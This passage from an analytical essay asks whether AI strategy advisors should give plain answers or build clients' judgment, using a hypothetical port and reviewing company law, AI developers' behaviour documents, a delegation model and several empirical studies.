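Company law partly supports them. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided they reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, though they may take advice. Australian law presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable if the director acted in good faith and first assessed the advice independently. Courts sometimes find that directors fell short. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*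 (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent when they approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the agreement.

Under these rules, directors should choose advisors carefully and think about the advice they get, but they don't have to be able to do the analysis themselves. Because the rules protect directors who rely on experts, they give boards a reason to buy answers. Delaware's rule also uses the word "person", so a board that relied directly on a chatbot could not be sure of the same protection, and it might be legally safer paying a consultant who uses the same chatbot.

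*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and thinkers. If AI does more of this work, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want, and people lose the means to make them respond. This can happen without any AI seeking power, because each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it, and those who hold back fall behind their competitors.

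This argument is also theoretical, and it suggests that competition could discourage clients from adopting judgment-building as a remedy. If answers alone produce equally good decisions, a port that spends weeks training its planners will fall behind a rival that doesn't. Advisors that build judgment would spread only if clients gained from them fairly soon, or if regulators or whole industries required them.

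In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed about how much control people should hand over to AI. Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

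Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also dismissed his rivals' positions as "vibes-based". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his own earlier remarks on the subject.

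In public, then, none of these executives argued for giving up human control, but they did not say where that would begin. Castro observes that the industry increasingly struggles to distinguish machines that govern people from machines that do more of their analysis and decision-making. Strategic advice falls somewhere in between. A board that has accepted every recommendation for ten years keeps all its formal powers but may no longer know how to use them.

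### Is the judgment good enough to be worth the trouble?

Much of the case depends on the assumption that managers' judgment is or could be valuable. This is open to doubt, because strategic decisions rarely meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, and managers' forecasting record is not reassuring. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* cites Wack's view that in times of rapid change managers' mental models become "a dangerously mixed bag" of detailed knowledge and dubious assumptions. Wack took this as a reason to work on the models, but it could also be a reason to give managers answers that don't depend on them.

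Supporters can reply that poor judgment is a reason to improve it, but they then have to show that managers can improve at a reasonable cost. That is difficult because slow feedback makes strategic judgment as hard to teach as to learn unaided. De Geus's solution was the flight simulator. In his *Stockton Lecture*, he pointed out that airlines make pilots practice in one before flying, while companies let managers learn by trial and error in the real business. With a computer model of the port, its managers could simulate ten bad years in an afternoon, and AI should make such models much cheaper to build. But the managers would also absorb the model's assumptions, so if it leaves out wind turbines, they probably will too.

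A more modest version of the position is easier to defend. The port's directors need to notice when the AI is answering the wrong question and to know what they want the port to become, but they don't need to forecast better than it does. People can plausibly learn to do both, though Shell's experience suggests they may lose the ability. If the port trains its planners once, before it decides on the second terminal, it should not assume they will still have the skill when it considers a third.

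## The case for choosing by task and by the client's wishes

Deciding whether to build a terminal is a small part of the port managers' work. Every day they assign cranes to ships, and every year they set fees and forecast traffic. Nobody proposes that an AI should quiz them before it schedules a crane, and even people who favor plain answers might hesitate to let a board get its idea of the port's purpose from an AI. So some people think the client should take answers for some tasks, build judgment through others, and make the final decision about which approach to use for each. This requires a way to sort the tasks and a client who can sort them well.

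### Sorting tasks by reasoning and by trust

*Can AI Do Strategy?* offers two ways to sort them, a causal ladder and a delegation ladder. The causal ladder consists of the four levels of strategic reasoning, which the essay illustrates with these examples:

- **Level 1, present trends.** A company that expects its sales to grow hires more staff. It doesn't need to know why sales are growing.
- **Level 2, familiar actions.** The delivery company DoorDash might notice that customers with coupons buy more, and send coupons to everyone. Closer analysis would show that coupons change what only some customers do, so the company should target those customers.
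- **Level 3, actions new to the firm.** Apple had done well by designing its own phone chips, and concluded that the same approach would improve its laptops.
- **Level 4, new models.** Sam Walton solved a supply problem by arranging Walmart's stores in a new geographic pattern.

AI can help at every level, but the human part gets harder at higher levels. At Level 1 people choose what to forecast, at Level 3 they judge whether a comparison holds, and at Level 4 they decide what the problem is. The essay describes an experiment on Level 3 reasoning by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, who compared how well people and eight AI models matched analogies to business problems. People overlooked many good analogies but rarely misapplied one, while the models missed few but proposed many false ones. The port could therefore ask an AI to list similar ports and have its planners strike out those that don't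 fit. Newer models may make fewer false matches, however.

The delegation ladder ranks AI systems by how much an organization lets them decide. Its four tiers resemble a human career.

| Tier | What the AI does | Example at the port | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyst | Gathers and summarizes information | A weekly digest of shipping news | People, who make every decision |
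| 2. Associate | Proposes options within a frame that people set | Three ways to phase the new terminal | People, because the AI only advises |
| 3. Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions within fixed limits | Daily crane and berth assignments | People, under formal rules for audits and for referring problems upward |
| 4. Chief executive | Proposes or makes major commitments | Committing $800 million to the terminal | Hard to settle, so liability and governance limit how far this can go |

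The essay predicts that organizations will give AI more discretion when people can score its decisions often and credibly, its mistakes are limited or reversible, someone can say what a good result would be, and someone can answer for it. Crane assignments do well on all four conditions, while the decision about the terminal does badly on nearly all of them. With crane assignments, the manager knows by evening how long each ship waited, and a bad day does little harm.

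These conditions lead to the essay's claim that AI will enter strategy where people can best measure its performance. An organization that can check results has little need to know how the AI reached them. Fred Jelinek, who ran speech recognition research at IBM, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. In financial trading, once firms trusted a measure showing that algorithms did better, competition quickly pushed decisions toward the machines. But the essay warns that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. For example, if a port scores a crane system on containers moved per hour, the system might leave the awkward containers until last.

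A task can be low on one ladder and still hard to delegate. Forecasting the port's traffic in eight years is Level 1 reasoning, but nobody can score the forecast for eight years. Deciding whether to change berth fees takes deeper causal reasoning, but the port could try a new fee at one berth and see the results within months.

The essay predicts where organizations will delegate and doesn't cover which skills they should keep, but the four conditions suggest a rule of thumb. The client can take the advisor's answers if the conditions hold, because poor results will expose a poor advisor. Otherwise, the client's own judgment may be the only check on the advice, and is worth building.

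One weakness of the rule is that planners may learn to frame the larger questions by doing easily measured tasks, such as quarterly traffic forecasts. If the port hands over all of those tasks, its planners may not be ready for the work that is harder to measure. A sensible way of sorting tasks would also account for what planners learn from each one.

### What AI developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both leave the choice largely to the client.

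*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, says Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest. The document also warns against paternalism and against assuming too much about what people "really" want.

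If the port's chief executive asks whether to build and wants only the answer, Claude should therefore normally give it. But if the executive had said last month that the planning team must learn to forecast, Claude would have a reason to suggest that the team try first.

This test fits a person better than an organization. The chief executive might reflect carefully and still endorse relying on the AI, because a successor will bear the harm. The test then depends on whose reflection counts, and the example about code doesn't help decide that.

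OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new Spec's five values are being faithful to what people intend, supporting human agency, limiting harm, being honest and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

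On its own, that description of agency could justify making every client do exercises. But OpenAI writes, in a passage the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants puts its own judgment in place of theirs. The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help the user reflect, for instance before sending an angry email. It should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them be.

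Under these rules, OpenAI's model would tell the chief executive whether to build. It could add that the plan depends on one shipping line, and perhaps that the planners have not yet made their own forecast. If the executive hears this and still wants only the recommendation, the model should respect that.

The two companies differ slightly. Anthropic lets a reasonable inference about the client's deeper interests change how Claude treats the request, while OpenAI wants its model to raise the point and leave the choice to the user. In practice the results may be similar. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person relies on Claude for emotional support, and Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

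Both documents describe aims that the models may not meet. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may depart from the constitution. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. A board that asks for a recommendation every month for ten years is a difficult case because it might endorse each request on reflection and still regret their combined effect.

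### When building judgment pays

A client who is free to choose still has to work out when the extra effort is worthwhile. Judgment-building pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the AI's advice is wrong or unavailable, and *d* is how much building the client's judgment raises the chance that the client copes when that happens. *L* is the loss that the client avoids by coping, and *c* is the extra cost of building their judgment.

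Suppose, with invented figures, that the port's managers spend an extra $20,000 of their time on a decision. This raises their chance of coping with bad advice by 10 percentage points, and coping would save $10 million. When the advice fails, the extra time is therefore worth an average of 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million. It breaks even if the advice fails one time in 50, so the break-even value of *p* is 2%. Different assumptions would change that figure a lot.

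| Situation | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| The example above | 2% |
| The AI's mistakes are harder to spot, so *d* is only 0.05 | 4% |
| The same skill serves five such decisions | 0.4% |
| It serves five decisions but loses a fifth of its value after each | 0.6% |
| A routine decision, with only $100,000 at stake | 200%, so it never pays |

As AI improves, *p* falls and the case for building judgment weakens. If the advice fails 5% of the time, the effort is worth $50,000, well above its cost. If it fails 1% of the time, the effort is worth only $10,000, and the managers should take the answer. A practice that made sense last year may therefore not be worth the time after an upgrade.

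But *p* also includes the chance that the advice is unavailable, because the vendor has an outage or the port can no longer afford the contract. Better models don't remove that risk. If the chance of a wrong answer falls from 5% to 0.5% while the chance of having no answer stays at 2%, *p* falls only from 7% to 2.5%. The effort in the first example is still worthwhile at that level.

Better AI may change the other terms too. The remaining mistakes may be subtler, which lowers *d*. The port may trust the AI with larger decisions, which raises *L*. AI could also make practice easier to provide, for example by building a simulation for the planners in an afternoon, which lowers *c*. Nobody can tell from the falling error rate alone which way the balance will move.

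The case for building a client's judgment is much stronger when the client can use one skill in many decisions. Learning to ask which assumption a plan depends on could help the port with every investment it makes, while learning the details of terminal financing might help once in twenty years. But Shell's internal consultants left no lasting trace of their methods after two to three years, so a skill may not last through five decisions without practice.

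The formula leaves out a possible harm. Managers who have practiced forecasting may become more confident and overrule good advice. Suppose *p* is 5% and the trained managers reject good advice one percentage point more often, losing $5 million each time. The expected cost is 0.95 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $47,500, which cancels nearly all of the $50,000 benefit. This harm matters more as AI improves, because more of the advice they might reject is good.

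For a routine decision the formula gives a clear answer, since no plausible *p* would make the effort worthwhile. It is less useful for the terminal, because the port makes such decisions too rarely to know whether its advisor fails 1% or 5% of the time, and it can't measure *d* without testing how its managers do when the advice is bad or missing. The board can still use the formula to see which numbers its choice depends on.

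### How sensible choices can add up to dependence

The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but a client's skill depends on how often it has taken answers before. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how skill and reliance change together when someone faces many similar tasks.

The model follows the person's skill, *s*, and the share of tasks that the person delegates to AI, *r*. Both run from 0 to 1. The AI's skill, *a*, stays constant. Over time,

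change in *s* = *s*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*rs*]

change in *r* = *κr*(1 − *r*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²].

In the first equation, the person learns from the tasks they do themselves and forgets in proportion to the tasks they delegate, with Δ setting how fast unused skill fades. In the second, the person delegates more when the AI's average error, (1 − *a*)², is smaller than their own, (1 − *s*)², and *κ* sets how fast they shift. The terms in front of the square brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

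The two equations form a loop. Someone who delegates more gets less practice and loses skill. This makes the AI look better by comparison, so the person delegates still more. The loop can also run the other way, as practice makes the AI less tempting. If the person always delegated 30% of tasks, and Δ were 2, skill would settle at about 0.54. But when reliance responds to performance, there are only two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with everything delegated. The outcome is path dependent, meaning that it depends on where the person starts.

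Suppose an AI has a skill of 0.5 and a person with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of the work to it, with Δ at 2 and *κ* at 3. Huang and Vishnoi use these settings to illustrate the model. At first, the AI's help lowers the person's average error from 0.36 to about 0.33. But the person ends up delegating everything, with no skill left and the AI's error of 0.25. Without the AI, the same person would have kept improving until the error reached zero. If they had started by delegating only 10% of the work, they would have ended with full skill.

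Huang and Vishnoi prove a general version of this. If people start out less skilled than the AI, then after some point they perform worse with it than they would have without it. Any early advantage is gone, at the latest, by the time someone practicing alone would have caught up with the AI. The loss is permanent for people who become dependent, but it shrinks toward zero for those who recover their skill, though they have still lost time.

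They also prove that a better AI makes more people dependent on it. Unless a person starts at an extreme, a good enough AI will tip them toward losing their skill. Overrating the AI has a similar effect, because people decide how much to delegate based on how good they think it is.

The result that AI users end up worse off depends on the strong assumption that people who practice alone eventually become perfect and so overtake any imperfect AI. That is doubtful for strategy, where feedback is slow and many managers never become good forecasters. If the port's planners could never match the AI, full delegation would give better forecasts for as long as the AI was available. The planners would still lose their skill, but the port would suffer only when it needed them to work without the AI or to check it.

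The model also fits the port's quarterly traffic forecasts better than its terminals, because it assumes many similar tasks with regular feedback. Huang and Vishnoi designed it to show what can happen in principle and have not fitted it to data on real people. They still find the same two outcomes under several other assumptions. In one version, people also learn by studying the AI's answers. If they learn this way as fast as unused skill fades, those who delegate everything keep half the AI's level of skill instead of none.

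One remedy in the paper is to add a penalty for delegation that reflects the future value of practice. In the example, adding 0.11 to the AI's error of 0.25 makes it equal to the person's own error of 0.36, so the person has no reason to delegate more. They still do 70% of tasks themselves, which raises their skill and makes the AI less attractive, and they end with full skill instead of none. A client who sorts tasks only by who does them better today will therefore tend to delegate too much, and a fairly small penalty can change the outcome.

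### Choosing before the deadline

All of this assumes that clients choose sensibly, and they may not. A chief executive with an hour left before a board meeting will ask for the answer, even if on a calmer day they would rather be trained. People also tend to misjudge how much they are learning.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied people who treat chatbots as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. Fifty-two participants donated their chat histories, about 140,000 prompts in all. People were often unaware that they relied on AI in this way, and expressed dissatisfaction once they saw an analysis of their own use. The sample is small, and deciding whether to leave a job isn't the same as advising a company. But the finding complicates a rule based on what people would endorse on reflection, because these participants seem to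 have reflected only after the researchers showed them the analysis.

Supporters of client choice can reply that clients can choose in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a business set rules for the people who use its AI tool. Anthropic calls such a business an operator, and Askell and colleagues explain that it can change Claude's default behavior and stop users from changing it back. Newsroom America describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits and users direct the model within the developers' limits.

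The port's board could therefore decide in January that managers get plain answers about cranes, berths and routine reports. For any irreversible commitment above $50 million, the tool would show its own estimate only after the planners had entered theirs. An executive in a hurry would then be delayed by the port's own policy rather than by a software company's opinion about how executives should think. The policy would also give the advisor better evidence of what the client endorses on reflection than a guess made during a rushed conversation. How firmly the tool should enforce such a default is partly a design question.

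The executive can easily evade a policy like this by asking another chatbot on a phone. Each new model also changes the break-even point, so the board would have to review the policy perhaps once a year. To write it well, the directors need to know which tasks taught their planners something useful. This will be easiest to learn while the port still employs people who have done the work themselves.

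## Do managers decide better with AI advice?

Managers with an AI advisor may decide better than managers without one, but worse than the AI would have decided alone. If so, the advice helps, but a board that reviews it before acting, assuming that the review improves the decision, is making the decision worse.

### A contest to forecast which products would sell

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, compared managers and AI in a forecasting tournament. In the fall of 2025 they chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where inventors raise money from the public to make new products. They asked people and 19 AI models which projects would raise the most. Nobody could look up the results, and no model could have learned them in training, because the campaigns had not ended.

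GPT-5 condensed each project's page to about 500 words, leaving out names and the money raised so far. Each model then compared every project with every other, once in each order, which made 870 comparisons. The more comparisons a project won, the higher it placed in the model's ranking. Together, 346 managers recruited online covered the same 870 comparisons, each making three. Three investors, all students or recent graduates of a leading MBA program, ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera.

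The researchers scored each ranking by Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree. If *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual place, and *n* is the number of projects, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)].

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. Because the formula squares the gaps between predicted and actual ranks, one large mistake lowers the score more than several small ones. With five projects, a forecaster who swaps first place with second and fourth with fifth scores 0.8, while one who puts the eventual winner last but the other four in the right order scores 0.

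| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Money captured by top five picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column shows how much a forecaster's top five picks raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The paper's introduction says the best person ordered "roughly 60%" of pairs correctly, but the results show 67%, so the gap between the best model and the best person is smaller than the introduction suggests.

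### How much thirty projects can show

The 870 comparisons all draw on the results of the same 30 projects, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. With so few projects, about one random ranking in 20 would score above 0.31, so the performance of the weakest investor and the combined managers could not be distinguished from guessing. The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time if the two were equally good.

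The contest also gave AI more chances to win by luck, because it included 19 models and only four human rankings. Most of the GPT-5 models also scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation, but their rankings were so alike that they count as little more than one extra success. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects, the GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the best, with somewhat lower scores. No people took part in the repeat, so the comparison with managers rests on the original 30 projects.

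A company that wanted to back five of the 30 projects would have done about as well by following the managers as by following one of the better models. Two projects, a finger ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised about $911,000 between them, which was 78% of what the top five raised. The last column therefore depends mostly on whether a forecaster spotted both. The managers did, even though they put the rest in nearly random order. The result rests on only two products, but it shows that the best forecaster may depend on whether a company needs the whole ranking or just the few big winners.

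### When a second opinion helps

Csaszar and colleagues also averaged the forecasts of people and models. The averaged forecasts of the best model and the best investor scored 0.67, better than the investor alone but worse than the model alone. No pairing of a person with a model beat the best model. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person who has the final say over a better forecaster adds mainly noise.

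A little algebra shows when the trap closes. Let *ρ*ₘ be the model's correlation with the results, *ρ*ₕ the person's, and *r* the correlation between their two forecasts. If both forecasts are on the same scale and count equally, their average has a correlation with the results of

(*ρ*ₘ + *ρ*ₕ)/√[2(1 + *r*)].

The correlation (*r*) between the investors' forecasts and those of the best models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. At an *r* of 0.58, averaging the forecasts of a model that scores 0.74 and an investor who scores 0.45 gives a score of 0.67, which matches the tournament's result. With the same two scores but an *r* of 0.2, the average would have scored 0.77 and beaten the model. The average beats the model when *r* is below about 0.29, so someone less accurate than the AI can still improve its forecast if their forecasts are different enough from the AI's.

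That was hard to do in the tournament, because everyone read the same 500 words. A port director who knows that the big shipping line's owners have quarreled has information the AI lacks, but one who only forms an opinion from the AI's traffic data probably doesn't.

The tournament's averages were calculated without anyone discussing anything with a model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments in which people did work with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small.

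The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when to trust the AI. Combinations did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text or images, although few of the experiments covered creation.

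These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and few involved decisions like a board's. The results are still uncomfortable for boards, because people tended to make the AI's decisions worse in tasks where it outperformed them, and AI outperforms people in more tasks as it improves.

### Ranking options and finding them

The tournament covered only one part of strategy, ranking options. Somebody else had already chosen the options, written them up in the same format and decided to judge them by the money raised. For the port, this would be like ranking 30 possible sites for a second terminal without asking whether to build one at all, which is the question at the top of the causal ladder.

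Kickstarter was also a convenient setting for forecasting because the results arrived within weeks and the forecasts had no effect on them. The port's traffic, by contrast, depends partly on how the rival port responds to a new terminal and on how well the port's own managers run the terminal. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that their tournament did not test problems that involve competitors' responses, execution, or longer time horizons.

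AI can also propose options. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had GPT-3.5, already an old model, write its own versions of business plans that founders had submitted to a European startup program. Investors showed at least as much interest in the AI's plans as in those of founders the program had accepted. The plans were therefore persuasive, but the study doesn't show whether the businesses would have succeeded.

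Generating options is a different task from defining the problem. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a trial in which 305 MBA students had AI help either while defining the problem or only once they were looking for solutions. AI help led them to consider more alternatives, but the paper's title suggests it also made them less focused. A planning team with twenty options and no clear view of what the port is trying to achieve may be worse off than a team with three options.

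### More reasons, but not clearly better choices

Managers who consult a chatbot usually want help thinking as well as a forecast. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, tested whether such help improves foresight. They showed video pitches from two startups to 348 people with business strategy experience. The startup selling a water bottle with a built-in filter later succeeded, while the one selling a charging and storage device for power sockets failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each startup, then picked the one they thought more likely to succeed.

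Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes for each startup. Without the time limit, 66% of participants with the chatbot and 62% without it picked the right startup. With the limit, the figures were 65% and 54%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The chatbot may still have made a difference. Across the timed and untimed groups combined, 65% of people with the chatbot were right, compared with 58% without it. With groups this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 percentage points worse to 18 points better. The experiment also used only one pair of startups, so it can't distinguish people with good foresight from people who chose correctly because they like water bottles.

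The effects on how people thought were much clearer. Without a time limit, the chatbot raised the number of different topics in participants' lists from about four to about nine. Participants with the chatbot more often considered matters beyond the customer, such as costs and competitors. But they wrote less about each topic and later remembered fewer of the points they had come up with themselves. They also reported more information overload, by around 0.6 to 0.7 of a standard deviation, and felt about half a standard deviation less ownership of their lists. They felt more rushed than participants without the chatbot, even when there was no time limit.

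A longer list helps only if the person writing it can tell which points matter. The chatbot could have helped more with that judgment, but the researchers had told it to provide pros and cons and to use only information from the pitches, so it could not compare the startups with similar ones elsewhere, as a good advisor would. The experiment is a fair test of a chatbot that makes lists, but weaker evidence about one that gives its own forecast and explains it.

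The loss of ownership may matter more in a company than it did in the experiment. Participants only picked a startup, while a port manager must defend a plan to the board and carry it out for years. The experiment gives some support to Schein's and de Geus's view that people hold back from other people's plans, but it measured how participants felt about a list, not how hard they would work for a plan.

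### Aristotle and the managers it helped

An advisor that organizes the client's thinking might do better than one that adds to a list. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) present Aristotle, a system they built to help managers form a theory of how their plan will create value, then test and revise that theory. The full version has ten AI assistants for different parts of the process. The researchers tested a smaller version with three: one proposed theories, one explained and coached, and one passed each request to the more suitable of the other two.

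In December 2024, 976 managers recruited online watched a short video on this way of reasoning. Each wrote a plan for a profitable startup that would halve food waste in restaurants within five years, then revised it with Aristotle, with ordinary GPT-4o or with no AI. Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o, and the two chatbots looked the same. Two experts graded the original and revised versions of every plan on a scale from one to five, without knowing which group its writer was in.

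The table shows how much more each group's results rose than those of similar managers without AI. Bold marks differences that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the AI had no effect.

| Managers | Quality with GPT-4o | Quality with Aristotle | Own estimate of success with GPT-4o | Own estimate of success with Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | **+0.26** | −0.03 | +1.7 points | **+3.3 points** |
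| 184 with at least ten years in management | +0.20 | **+0.42** | +0.8 points | +4.0 points |
| 113 with PhDs | +0.55 | +0.16 | **+4.7 points** | **+8.4 points** |

On average, the ordinary chatbot improved managers' plans a little. Aristotle didn't, though managers who used it became more optimistic. The exception was experienced managers, whose plans improved with Aristotle. Managers with PhDs raised their estimated chance of success by 8.4 percentage points, but their plans did not get reliably better.

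Camuffo and colleagues think a system like Aristotle has to suit its user. Experienced managers know what works in practice, so they can check a neat theory against it and ask for changes. People with PhDs may recognize the language of cause and effect, find it convincing and ask nothing further. In line with this, 64% of the PhD holders with Aristotle sent it only one message, compared with 34% of those with GPT-4o.

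The chats only partly support this explanation. The rate at which people asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine their ideas was above the researchers' comparison figure for experienced managers (36% against 26%) and below the one for PhD holders (36% against 41%). But the rate with Aristotle was the same for both groups, so they may have used it more similarly than the explanation suggests.

The contrast between the two groups is also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation", but their confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale. Some of that increase may have been justified, because their plans were better. PhD holders may also have written better plans with ordinary GPT-4o, although that result could easily be chance (*p* = 0.099). Their problem seems to have been with Aristotle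 rather than AI in general.

These groups are small, with about 40 to 60 people for each kind of help. The researchers also compared many outcomes across several groups, and the gain for experienced managers was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). This is enough to justify a larger trial, but not yet to buy different software for experienced managers. The researchers deliberately made the test hard for Aristotle by using a simple problem and a cut-down system. The full version might do better, or its extra steps might put people off.

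Still, on average, managers wrote worse plans with a tool designed around sound reasoning than with an ordinary chatbot using the same model. This should concern people who want advisors to build judgment. Managers who used the tool may have learned something that would help with their next plan, but the experiment ended before they had to write one.

### Advice that helped some owners and hurt others

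*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a field experiment in Kenya that measured what happened to real businesses rather than relying on experts' grades. The trial lasted five months and, according to an early version of the paper (Otis and colleagues, 2024), included 640 business owners. The researchers randomly chose which owners got an AI mentor, based on GPT-4, that they could ask for advice over WhatsApp.

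On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the mentor, while those already doing well may have done over 15% better. The second figure is less certain than the first, but the mentor's effects on the two groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Strong owners differed from the others in which advice they chose to put into practice. The researchers found no sign that strong owners asked better questions or got better answers.

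This is the best evidence here that a client's judgment matters. Both groups had the same advisor and similar advice, and their results depended on what they did with it. But the strong owners may have had other advantages, such as savings to pay for a good idea or loyal customers who forgave a bad one, so it is hard to tell whether they chose better or were better able to carry out what they chose.

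Both sides can cite this result. Supporters of building judgment can argue that owners need to learn how to choose among suggestions before they get a machine that produces unlimited suggestions. Supporters of giving answers can argue that the weak owners needed one sound recommendation that fit their business, because they were badly placed to choose among several. The trial doesn't settle this, because it compared owners with and without the mentor and did not vary how the mentor gave advice.

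### The same advice for everyone

Choosing among suggestions is harder when they all lean the same way. In *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) reports on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, which the researchers summarized in *Harvard Business Review*. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each simulation posed a business dilemma with two options, such as planning for the long or the short term, or using technology to replace workers or to assist them.

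The models usually chose the same, fashionable side, although advice fitted to each company should have varied. They preferred long-term plans to short-term ones and assisting workers to replacing them. In many cases, rewording the question or asking for pros and cons made little difference. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, which summarizes the same study, adds that detailed descriptions of the company weakened these preferences only modestly. The researchers' explanation is that the text models learn from presents words such as "augmentation" favorably, but not words such as "commoditization".

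Uniform advice can still be good advice. Doctors tell nearly all smokers to quit, and perhaps most companies should plan further ahead. The simulations had no real results to compare the advice with, so they can't show how often it was wrong. The tournament also suggests that models can tell options apart when they have detailed descriptions and a question with a definite answer. A choice between "long term" and "short term" gives them much less information.

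The greater danger is to a company's advantage over its rivals, because a forecast that everyone can buy is still useful but doesn't put anyone ahead. If the port and its rival up the coast ask similar models the same question, the models may advise both to build for the long term, and both new terminals could end up half empty. In the tournament, the rankings of most GPT-5 models correlated with one another at 0.80 or more, so companies that relied on them would have backed many of the same projects and made many of the same mistakes.

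The experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim may not contradict this, even though the chatbot made people's lists less like the average list. Their measure adds up differences topic by topic, so longer lists tend to look more unusual. The chatbot may have given people more to write down without giving them more original ideas.

Clients can correct for an AI's bias if they know about it. Rogelberg reports that the researchers still recommend AI for generating alternatives and finding blind spots, as long as managers challenge its preferences. The port's planners would first need to know which answer is fashionable. They could then ask for the best case for a cheap, short-lived extension before they look at the case for a forty-year terminal.

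### Where the client should defer

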